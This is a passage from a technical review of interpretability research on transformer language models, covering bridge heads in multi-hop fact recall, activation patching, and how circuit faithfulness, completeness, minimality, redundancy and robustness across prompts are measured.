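Here $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ is the width of the model and $H$ is the number of heads. For the smallest GPT-2, with a width of 768, 12 heads and 16-bit values, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The bound requires a second layer only when the chain has more than a million hops, so the evidence for one lookup per stage has to come from the patching.

The small model's bridges were all at the last token, whereas Biran and colleagues found the first bridge at the subject in models trained on ordinary text. The small model was trained on thousands of explicit multi-hop questions, which are rare in ordinary text, so the best place to search for a bridge may depend on how the model learned to combine facts.

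### An output that does not work as an input

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained GPT-2 models on separate facts of the form a→b and b→c, then tested them on a→c. In their patching experiment, they gave the model the first half of the chain, saved the internal value from which it would output b, and inserted that value in place of b in the second half. If the model treats the saved value as equivalent to b, it should answer c. On combinations it hadn't seen in training, it failed completely at every layer.

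The reason is that nothing in the training data requires the model to represent b the same way when it is the answer as when it is in the question. In the capital puzzles, a model could learn to say "Canada" after Oshawa and "Ottawa" after Canada using two unrelated representations of Canada. A head that copied the first representation would not help the model recall that Ottawa is Canada's capital.

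Lin and colleagues fixed this by adding training examples in which the model repeats b when given b. They call this an identity bridge. The patch then worked, and the model could answer two-hop questions it had never seen. With one kind of first relation, accuracy was close to 100%, but it fell steadily as they increased the number to nine.

The repaired models may still not be reasoning in two steps. Lin and colleagues also studied a simplified model that adds up the vectors for all the tokens in a question and multiplies the sum by one matrix:

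$$f(X) = \Big(\sum_t E_{x_t}\Big) W_{\text{proj}}$$

Each token contributes a fixed set of logits, so the model cannot first find b and then use it. Yet with the identity bridge, it also answered unseen two-hop questions. A proof for the simplest case shows that training pushes a's own logits towards c because that lets related facts share the same parameters. GPT-2's logits had a similar structure, and its accuracy fell in a similar way as the number of relations grew.

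So a model can learn a direct link from a to c even if a and c never appeared together in its training data. A filter based on co-occurrence would miss it. Dropping the first relation from the question, as Biran and colleagues did, is more likely to expose the link.

Lin and colleagues used the same kind of shortened prompt on pretrained models, for example asking in which city a novel "was born" without mentioning its author. After they fine-tuned the models on single facts, the models gave the author's birthplace a higher probability on this prompt, especially where they had learned to answer the two-hop question. Lin and colleagues interpreted this as a direct link from novel to city. But a model with broad knowledge might also infer that the question is about the author and reach the city through the author. The same ambiguity affects the filter in *Hopping Too Late*, which may have removed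 some genuine two-step answers.

### Taking the bridge from another fact

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested whether a model represents the bridge the same way regardless of which fact it came from. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities and 273,600 two-hop questions. They kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop questions, so the model learned these facts but was never trained to combine them.

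They then replaced the model's representation of the bridge, at the first relation's position in layer 5, with one of the same entity from a different fact. In the capital puzzles, the "Canada" from Halifax would replace the "Canada" from Oshawa. If the later layers use both in the same way, the answer should still be Ottawa. They also took steps to ensure that the answer wasn't already present at the next position, and checked that replacing the representation with noise lowered accuracy.

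Early in training, the swap usually failed. It began to work about when the model began to answer new combinations of practised facts. Swaps using unpractised facts began to work later, as the model improved on questions that started with such a fact. The timing suggests that a shared representation of the bridge lets the model generalise, but the fact that these changes happened together doesn't prove it.

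A shared bridge was not enough when the second fact was one that the model had never practised combining:

| First fact practised in two-hop questions? | Second fact practised? | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| No | Yes | partial success, late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | near chance | 97% |
| No | No | near chance | 84% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to which layers learn the second fact. When the model answers a single question about Canada's capital, the lower layers retrieve Ottawa and the upper layers turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve Canada, so the upper layers have to retrieve Ottawa, which they can't do if they never did it in training. Biran and colleagues proposed the same problem, and Zhang and colleagues study it in a setting where they know which facts the model was trained on and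 how.

The looped model in the last column runs its data through the same four layers twice. The layers that store Canada's capital therefore run again after Canada has appeared, which is roughly what back-patching does by hand. Looped models scored lower on text based on Wikidata facts, at 62% to 79% in the two rows where the standard model was near chance. The post on GPT-6 Astra also suggests that looping suits hidden multi-step reasoning, because a model can retrieve facts from its early layers several times.

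In the failures in the bottom two rows, the standard model can form the right bridge and a head can carry it to the right place, but nothing downstream can use the bridge. Patching that head would barely change the answer, so in a search for bridge heads, a low patching score would be weak evidence about what a head carries.

### Heads found on correct answers

Researchers usually look for important heads on prompts that the model answers correctly, since it is hard to study how a model gets from Oshawa to Ottawa when it gives a different answer. The resulting scores therefore describe only correctly answered prompts. In Liu and colleagues' data, GPT-J answered the multi-hop question and all its separate parts correctly in 408 of 2,877 cases (14%), and Llama 3 8B did so in 1,214 of 3,428 (35%).

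A model can also reach correct answers by different routes. Suppose that out of 100 correct answers, 60 need the bridge, 15 use only a shortcut, and 25 could come from either. Removing every bridge head would break 60 answers. If a researcher first filtered out the 40 questions with a working shortcut, removing the same heads would break all the remaining answers. Both results would be accurate, but the heads would account for 100% of two-hop answers only in the filtered set.

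Liu and colleagues sort questions into three groups: those where the model answers the question and all its parts correctly, those where it knows the parts but fails to combine them, and those where it fails both the whole question and at least one part. These groups leave out questions that the model gets right despite failing one of the parts, which are among the likeliest cases of a shortcut.

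A fair estimate would start with a sample of prompts chosen before anyone looks at the model's answers. The researchers would then sort the prompts by whether the model knows each fact, whether it combines them and whether a shortcut is available, and measure the heads' effect $E_g$ in each group $g$. If $\pi_g$ is the group's share of all prompts, the overall effect is

$$E = \sum_g \pi_g E_g$$

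For example, suppose that patching the bridge heads moved the answer to the donor's country on 80% of the prompts that the model got right, 40% of those where it knew the parts but failed to combine them, and 10% of the rest. With the Llama 3 8B counts, the overall rate would be 46%, not 80%. The separate rates would also be worth reporting, because a drop from 80% to 40% would suggest that something other than the heads limits the model on many of its failures.

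Accuracy is a poor measure for such an experiment, since a patch can't break an answer that was already wrong. The change in the logit of the type-corrected answer can be measured on every prompt. The target should also be based on the country the model associates with the city, even if that country is wrong. If the model places Oshawa in Japan, a working bridge head will push the answer to a capital puzzle towards Tokyo, and scoring only Ottawa would count that as a failure. Asking the model for the country in a separate one-hop question would show which capital to use as the target.

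Researchers should keep the number of solved examples in the prompt fixed, because it changes the heads' effect. Amplifying heads on failing prompts, as Kim and colleagues did, can show whether the heads are able to influence those answers, but not how much they normally contribute. Researchers should also choose the heads using one part of the sample and measure their effect using another, because some heads score high by chance.

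## Testing whether a small set of heads is enough

Patching heads 30 and 31 of layer 24 can redirect Gemma's answer while the rest of the model works normally. But these heads are the circuit for the task only if they can produce the answer with the rest of the model disabled, and the rest cannot produce it without them. Either condition can hold without the other, and testing them requires ablation.

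### Faithfulness and completeness

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* turns the two claims into scores. Let $m$ be some measure of the behaviour, such as the average logit difference between Ottawa and Toronto. The experimenter measures it in four conditions: in the full model, $m(M)$; with everything outside the circuit ablated, $m(C)$; with only the circuit ablated, $m(M \setminus C)$; and with everything ablated, $m(\varnothing)$. All the ablations are mean ablations. Then

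$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The second name is confusing, because a lower score is better.

Suppose the full model puts Ottawa 5 logits ahead of Toronto, and the lead is 0 with everything ablated. The circuit alone gives a lead of 4.4, and the model without the circuit gives 2.5. Faithfulness is 4.4 / 5 = 0.88, and completeness is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. Half of the lead remains when the circuit's heads are ablated, so the circuit is an incomplete explanation despite its high faithfulness.

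The two scores sum to 1.38. If the components' contributions were additive, the rest of the model would supply exactly what the circuit lacked, and the scores would sum to 1. A sum above 1 suggests that the circuit and the rest of the model can do some of the same work, as in an OR gate, and a sum below 1 that each needs the other, as in an AND gate.

*Interpretability in the Wild* used a stricter version of completeness for its "John and Mary" circuit. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing $K$ from the full model should leave similar results:

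$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

With $K$ empty, this compares the circuit with the full model, as faithfulness does. With $K$ equal to the whole circuit, it compares the fully ablated model with the model with only the circuit ablated, as the completeness score does. The subsets in between are extra tests, but there are far too many to run them all, since a circuit of 38 heads has about 275 billion subsets.

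The researchers therefore tested only a sample of subsets. Their circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference of 3.56, and it behaved much like the full model when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. They then searched greedily for the worst case, adding one component at a time to $K$ to widen the gap between the circuit and the model. The gap reached 3.09 logits, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. The subsets that produced it mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no obvious interpretation. So the model could still do something that the circuit could not, and neither of the two simple scores would have revealed this.

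The 87% also depends on the MLP layers, because the researchers ablated only heads and left every MLP layer working. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLP layers after the first destroyed the behaviour. This dependence matters more for recalling a capital than for copying a name already in the sentence, because MLP layers probably do much of the fact lookup.

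### Minimality

A circuit that contains the whole model is perfectly faithful and complete, so a third test asks whether each component is needed. *Interpretability in the Wild* requires that for every component $v$ there is some set $K$ of other circuit components for which

$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because a head with a substitute may seem unnecessary until the substitute has gone too. Every head in the "John and Mary" circuit passed, but the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

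Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate four strengths of minimality for a circuit that is already faithful:

| Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the model has fewer components |

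Local minimality does not imply the next level, because components can cancel each other. Suppose one head adds 3 logits, a second adds 2 and a third subtracts 2, and a faithful circuit must give a total close to 3. Removing only the first, second or third head changes the total to 0, 1 or 5 respectively, so each removal breaks the circuit. But removing the second and third together leaves the total at 3, and the circuit still works. Hadad and colleagues make the same point with a small logic circuit. A common way to shrink a circuit is to remove components one at a time until no more can be removed, which guarantees only local minimality.

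### Backup heads and opposing heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had started to copy the name instead. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. They suspected that GPT-2 had learned these backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

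Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much it added directly to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers, so the logit should fall by at least the amount of that contribution. On most prompts and in most layers, it fell by less. In one example, ablating the heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more than usual. McGrath and colleagues note that the compensation is only partial on average.

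Other components, such as GPT-2 small's negative name movers, work against the right answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. In the Chinchilla model, late MLP layers lower the logit of the top answer, but they lower it less when an attention layer that raises it is ablated. This also reduces the effect of an ablation, even if no backup head takes over.

These invented cases show how backup and opposing heads affect the scores. In each case, the full model's lead is 5 logits and the fully ablated model's is 0.

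| Heads in the model | Proposed circuit | Circuit alone | Circuit removed | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main head (+5), backup (+3, only if the main head fails) | Main head | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Same | Main head and backup | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Supporting heads (+7), opposing heads (−2) | Supporting heads | 7 | −2 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| One head +5, one +2, one −2 | First head | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

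Omitting a backup head from the circuit affects only completeness, not faithfulness. Backup heads also distort a sweep that ablates one head at a time, because ablating the main head causes a drop of only 2 logits and ablating the backup causes none. Omitting opposing heads pushes faithfulness above 1, so a score of 1.4 indicates that the circuit is missing parts, not that it is unusually good.

The last row is the most troubling. The circuit gets perfect scores although it omits two active heads, because their effects cancel. Testing every subset of the circuit wouldn't reveal the omission, since no subset contains either head. Something similar may have happened in GPT-2 small, where a simpler version of the "John and Mary" circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 logits of the full model, while the larger circuit came within 0.46. Removing random subsets and whole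 classes of heads did show that the simpler version was incomplete.

### Heads that matter only together

Most searches for important heads patch one head at a time, so they can miss heads that have an effect only as a group. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) give an example in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*. They rounded the activations of Qwen3-4B to four bits, a way to run models with less compute. On a task where the model had to find the value paired with a given key among 16 pairs in the prompt, this lowered accuracy from 52% to 42%. They then restored the unrounded outputs of selected heads and measured how much of the lost log-probability returned.

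None of the 12 highest-ranked heads had a detectable benefit when tested individually. Restoring the top 30 of the model's 1,152 heads together recovered 0.71 of the loss (95% interval 0.57 to 0.84). Two other models showed a similar pattern, with group recoveries of 0.74 and 0.59. But when the task was to continue a repeated sequence, between 7 and 11 of the top 12 heads helped individually, depending on the model. A sweep over single heads can therefore work well for one task and fail for another in the same model.

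This may be partly because later components respond to a restored head. For six of the 12 heads in Qwen3-4B, restoring the output only where it feeds directly into the logits helped, but the benefit was no longer detectable when the restored output also reached the later layers. Restoring the 30 heads reverses 71% of the damage from rounding. This doesn't mean they perform 71% of retrieval, because the rounded model could still do most of the task without restoring them.

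Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar pattern in how Gemma-3-27B completes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "fright", the second line might end in "night". They patched in values from a run where the first line ended in a different word, such as "fear". Replacing the entire residual stream at the line break, at the best layer, made the completion rhyme with the new word 63% of the time. Patching single heads at the line break, in layers 27 to 45, had no measurable effect.

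A different method identified the relevant heads by ranking them on how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyming word. Patching the top one, two or three did almost nothing, but patching the top five raised the rate of the new rhyme to 46%, which is 73% of the 63% achieved by the full replacement. Path patching, a stricter version that carried over only what the heads had read from the rhyming word, reached 57%, or 90% of the full effect. Path patching more heads worked less well, and the rate fell to 32% with fifteen. Random sets of heads never produced the new rhyme. The shares of 73% and 90% are rough, because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts and the 95% interval around the 63% runs from 48% to 78%.

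Some of the jump probably comes from counting rhymes, which, like measuring accuracy, can miss partial effects. That explanation doesn't apply to the retrieval study, which measured log-probability and could have detected small changes.

Single-head results are also less stable than results for larger components. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, repeated a patching sweep over 42 components of Qwen3.6-27B with four different random pairings of donor and receiving prompts. Between 15 and 23 components were significant in each sweep, but only 14 were significant in all four. Ten of the 12 components that were significant in some sweeps but not others were single heads.

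Patching components together can also fail. In another of Mazaheri's tasks, the prompt contains a passage, say in Japanese, and a table that assigns a symbol to each of several languages. To give the symbol for the passage's language, the model must first identify the language, which is therefore the bridge concept. Replacing the residual stream near the end of the prompt at layer 42 made the model choose the symbol for the donor's language 42.5 percentage points more often than other wrong symbols. Replacing the outputs of all 14 attention and MLP blocks in layers 36 to 42 gave a difference of only 2.5 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

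The 14 blocks might have failed because the residual stream also contains what earlier layers wrote. Another possibility, which Mazaheri raises, is that the saved outputs were incompatible with the rest of the receiving run. Whatever the reason, transferring the bridge concept was not enough to change the answer. Patching only the attention output of layer 39 made the donor's language almost as readable as patching the whole stream there, but it switched the answer to the donor's symbol in only 1 of 80 pairs, compared with 29 for the stream. Patching Gemma's layer-24 heads worked much better, putting the new capital first on more than 40% of prompts in one transfer.

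### A head circuit that does well

One recent head circuit passes a demanding version of the faithfulness test. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models short stories about boxes. Box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, and then R and S swap contents. The model should answer that box R now contains the sock.

The search used path patching to work backwards from the answer, first identifying the heads that retrieve the object, then the heads that guide those, and so on through five stages. Oh and Demberg then removed any head that contributed less than 1% and tested the remaining heads on 300 new examples, with all other heads mean-ablated. The lead in this table is the average logit margin of the right object over the other candidates.

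| Model | Heads kept | Accuracy: model | Accuracy: circuit | Accuracy: random heads | Lead: model | Lead: circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 8.87 | 2.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 17.83 | 14.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 2.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 4.72 | 3.70 |

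The random sets, which contain as many heads as the circuit, have an accuracy close to one in three, the rate expected from guessing among three objects. In Gemma 2 9B, fewer than 6% of the heads raise accuracy from chance to 89%. This is a far stronger result than showing that a patch can change the answer.

With random heads as the zero point (their lead was −0.57), the same circuit's faithfulness is 0.83 by accuracy but only 0.35 by lead. It usually ranks the right object first, but by a much smaller lead than the full model. In Gemma 3 12B the two figures are 0.85 and 0.80, so its larger circuit reproduces the model's behaviour more fully. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuit's lead is almost three times the model's, though their accuracy is the same. The heads outside the circuit may be suppressing the right answer or adding noise.

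Oh and Demberg don't report what happens when they remove the circuit and keep everything else, so the completeness score is unknown. They acknowledge that redundant or backup components may be missing from the circuit. In Gemma 2 9B, pruning also removed every head from one of the five stages, which supplies information about which box holds which object. That information may already have been in the residual stream, since the test left the stream and the MLP layers in place. The 38 heads are enough only if other parts of the model supply their input.

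### How small depends on the test

A circuit's size means little without the faithfulness it had to reach. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this on the "John and Mary" task. Starting from GPT-2 small, Elimadi continued training one copy on ordinary text and trained another on the same text to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input vectors. Both copies still chose the right name more than 99% of the time. The network has 32,491 connections between its heads, MLP layers, input and output, and Elimadi kept the highest-ranked ones until the circuit was faithful enough:

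| Faithfulness required | Connections, ordinary training | Connections, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the ordinary model, 3% of the connections are enough for 85% faithfulness, but 95% faithfulness takes almost half of them. Whether the circuit counts as sparse therefore depends on the faithfulness threshold. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so somewhat smaller circuits might also reach these thresholds, but this can't account for a sixteenfold difference in size.

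The table also shows that circuit size depends on how the model was trained. The adversarially trained copy needs an eighth as many connections at 95% but about twice as many at 70%, so which model has the smaller circuit depends on the threshold.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained GPT-2 to use as few attention links between tokens as possible while still predicting text almost as well as before. It ended up using 0.22% of them. They then had both versions repeat a string of letters, and counted the heads needed to explain 90% of the preference for the right letter. The original needed 61 of its 144 heads, and the retrained version needed nine. The reduction was usually smaller across the other tasks and models, and the overall range was 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. The number of heads in a circuit therefore depends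 partly on how the model was trained, not only on the task.

The number of heads in the circuit also depends on the kind of ablation. Draye and colleagues tried both setting outputs to zero and replacing them with a mean, and for each model they reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. The two differ because a mean preserves whatever the averaged prompts have in common. If those prompts are all capital puzzles, each mean-ablated head still passes on the information that a capital should follow, so the heads that supply this information won't seem necessary. If half of the prompts ask for calling codes, the mean carries less of that information, and those heads may become part of the circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* averaged over sentences with three unrelated names so that ablation would also remove the information that one name appears twice.

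A faithfulness score can also depend on the exact replacement values. Hadad and colleagues found that circuits chosen by sampling a limited set of values in image models could stop matching the full network after tiny changes. Their method can prove that a circuit matches throughout a range of values, but they demonstrated it on vision networks used to test such proofs, not on language models.

### What the bridge-head studies have tested

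None of the studies of bridge heads appears to have run its chosen heads with the other heads ablated, so none of the lists has a faithfulness score. Hong and colleagues' 73% for Gemma is how often a transplanted country reaches the top ten while the rest of the model works normally, not a faithfulness score. Kim and colleagues' amplification tests also left the rest of the model running. The knowledge-editing study of GPT-2 Large restored heads one at a time, which can't show that the group is enough.

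More evidence comes from removing heads. Sun and colleagues' top 40 heads pass the completeness test when it is measured by accuracy, which fell almost to zero without them. But a set of heads that the model needs for any kind of question would also pass. Ablating Kim and colleagues' general pools reduced the probability of the right answer by a factor of about eight at most. Converting that drop into a completeness score would require a run with everything ablated, and a right answer whose probability falls from 80% to 10% might still be the model's first choice. The preprint reports no removal test for the Gemma pairs.

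Minimality has received the least attention. Kim and colleagues checked it partially by using ablation to screen candidate heads. Sun and colleagues cut off their ranking at a round number, the top 40 heads, so some may be unnecessary.

A fair faithfulness test for Gemma should test only the narrower claim that these heads supply the country. Ablating all the other heads at every position would also destroy the pattern of the puzzle and the lookup at the city's name, so the model would fail regardless of what the bridge heads did. A better test would ablate heads only at the last position, replacing their outputs with averages over capital puzzles about many countries. This would keep the request for a capital but remove most of the information about which country is meant. If restoring the two main pairs of heads then brought back most of Ottawa's lead, those pairs would be nearly enough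 to supply the country. Ablating only those pairs in an otherwise normal run would show how much of the lead comes from other heads or from a direct link between the cities.

With so few heads, the strict version of completeness is also practical to test. The six pairs from the company puzzles have 64 subsets, so testing each subset in both the circuit and the full model on 100 prompts would take 12,800 runs. That is about a sixth as many as patching all 736 pairs once on 100 prompt pairs.

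## Whether a circuit is unique and holds on other inputs

Even if the two main pairs of heads in Gemma passed all of these tests, a different set of heads might pass them too, and both sets might fail if someone reworded the question about Oshawa. Researchers have found both problems in circuits for other tasks.

### Many perfect circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each subnetwork with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

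Each of these circuits also had many possible interpretations. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues counted every way of assigning gates to neurons that fitted the neurons' values, and found about 536 per circuit on average. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. For each algorithm they found perfect matches, 159 in total, where intervening on the neurons always changed the output as the algorithm predicted.

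The 85 circuits are probably not 85 separate mechanisms. The search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so a working circuit plus one harmless neuron could count as a second circuit. It also tested whether each circuit was sufficient, but not whether the network failed without it. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest or sparsest candidate still left more than one explanation.

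Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered that number, at least up to four gates. A language model uses the same parts for many tasks, so it may have fewer alternative explanations than its size suggests.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for the same problem in language models. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model should predict the target next. The task is the same for common and rare words. The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training text and added a mixed set as a control. They searched for a circuit three times for each of these five word sets in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to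 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The search method, ACDC, goes through the connections between heads and MLP layers and cuts each one whose removal barely changes the output. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, so the circuits were necessary as well as largely sufficient.

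The overlap in this table is the Jaccard index of the circuits' connections:

| Model | Connections kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
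| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different word-frequency bands differ a lot in structure, but each works almost as well on the other bands as on its own. Most of the structural difference has little to do with word frequency, since repeating the search within one band changes the circuit nearly as much. In the 1.4B model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three searches on the same band.

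A search that cuts connections one at a time could easily produce this pattern. If either of two connections can do the same job, the search can cut one but must then keep the other. Small differences between prompts can change which one it keeps.

The connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. Requiring a connection to appear in all five was too strict, since the connections that remained recovered only 14% in the 1.4B model.

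In the 1.4B model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found with more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones, a difference the averages hide. The rarer-word circuits were somewhat larger and contained more of the common-word circuits' connections than vice versa. So the circuits are not fully interchangeable, even if they carry out the same computation.

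Two further results are less convincing than they appear. According to the paper, connections specific to one band help other bands 81–97% as much as their own. But in every model, the gain on the band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the five-condition core and the full circuit, so the added connections may have included some that several bands share, which would help those bands too. The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands, and in the four larger models the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time. In the 160M and 410M models they made this swap at the final layer, where the stream may already hold the finished answer, in which case the swap could succeed however different the earlier steps were.

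The researchers also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms where two exist. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token tells the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, ablating attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall from the table, and ablating MLP layers did the reverse. In these six, circuits transferred almost perfectly between inputs that used the same rule. A circuit for one rule scored only 58% on the other, where guessing between the two rules' answers would score 50%.

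Transfer was also high on a second task, subject-verb agreement, though rarer words didn't consistently give larger circuits as they had on the first task. Both tasks are simple, however, and neither requires recalling a fact such as Canada's capital. ACDC also keeps or cuts a connection at all token positions at once, so it can't distinguish two circuits that use the same connection at different positions. The results also don't show whether the models contain several redundant routes or the search finds several equally good descriptions of one route.

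### Keeping a head or keeping its connections

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also shows how much a circuit's score depends on what the test leaves intact. A connection-level test keeps only the connections that the search selected, while a component-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any head or MLP layer with at least one selected connection. In the 1.4B model, the core found in all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% at the connection level and about 97% at the component level. The 85-point difference came entirely from connections outside the proposed circuit.

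A component-level test is appropriate for a list of heads, but a good result does not support any particular account of how they are connected. Oh and Demberg's test of 38 heads in Gemma 2 9B, for example, left all the connections among those heads in place. Its 89% accuracy is evidence that the heads nearly suffice, but not that information follows the five stages found by path patching.

### Rewording the prompt

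Changing a sentence's pattern can alter a circuit more than changing its words. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tests this with tasks such as subject–verb agreement, where "The book on the table" takes a singular verb and "The books on the table" takes a plural one. The researchers identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences written in different patterns. In GPT-2 small, the patterns fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections.

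They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the same task in endless ways. But they compare the circuits mainly by structure, which the copying study found to be a poor guide to function. In their one example of a functional failure, patching a circuit that favoured plural verbs in one sentence made the model favour singular verbs in another. Testing each pattern's circuit on all the other patterns would show how common such failures are.

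Training models with fewer non-zero parameters didn't clearly help. Circuits for different patterns overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

Some instability comes from the scoring method, and better scoring can reduce it. A common method, EAP-IG, changes the input gradually from a corrupted prompt to a clean one, then multiplies the total change in an internal value by the output's average sensitivity to that value. Suppose the value rises by 10 while the sensitivity is 0, then stays constant while the sensitivity is 1. If each stage takes half the steps, EAP-IG gives a score of 5, although the change had no effect on the output. An alternative, CEAP, multiplies each small change by the sensitivity at that moment and gives 0. The circuits it found were at least as stable as those from EAP-IG across new prompts drawn from the same pattern.

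Scores for single sentences can be unstable, but this is less worrying because extreme values usually come from dividing by a very small preference in the full model. On one sentence, the circuit's error relative to the full model's behaviour was 0.267 with 31 connections but about 80 with a larger circuit.

### Harmless sentences that break a known circuit

The "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2 small is probably the best-known circuit of attention heads. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for sentences on which it fails. They left the circuit's connections unchanged and replaced the values on all other connections with those from a corrupted prompt about different people. They measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's for a million pairs of prompts.

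The average divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. The worst case was an ordinary sentence for the task, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model's top answer was "Tiffany", but the circuit's was "them".

This test was harsher than the one used when the circuit was discovered, because the corrupted prompts could also mention a different place and object. When the places and objects matched, the average divergence fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In the ten worst cases, the circuit output either the subject's name or a name from the corrupted prompt.

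uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, because "kiss" and "necklace" often appeared among the worst cases in the harsher test. The ten worst cases give this idea only weak support. Six involve one of these objects, but four of the six are the same sentence about Erica and Justin, and the other four cases involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names. The circuit may therefore lack components that track gender.

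Another circuit from GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matched the full model's.

Small tests can miss rare failures. If a circuit fails on 1% of inputs, 100 random prompts have a 37% chance of including no failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to set a fairly tight upper limit on the 99th percentile of the error with 95% confidence. The Gemma experiments, with at least 100 prompts each, can estimate typical effects but provide little information about rare exceptions.

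### Whether a head has one job

A head can also behave differently outside the task used to identify it. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text. In the paper's examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku and in earlier work, heads rarely behaved on ordinary text as results from a narrow task had suggested.

Researchers already knew that one head helped measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broader text, it also linked the two tokens of years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". These three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. A head's output is a vector with many dimensions, so the head can write unrelated information in different directions,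 which later layers can read separately. Patching the whole head transfers all of this information, even if the task depends on only one part.

In another case, the original description was too narrow. Earlier work had identified a head that selected the answer to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it seemed to retrieve any earlier content the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think this may be a single behaviour, but they couldn't describe it precisely enough to test.

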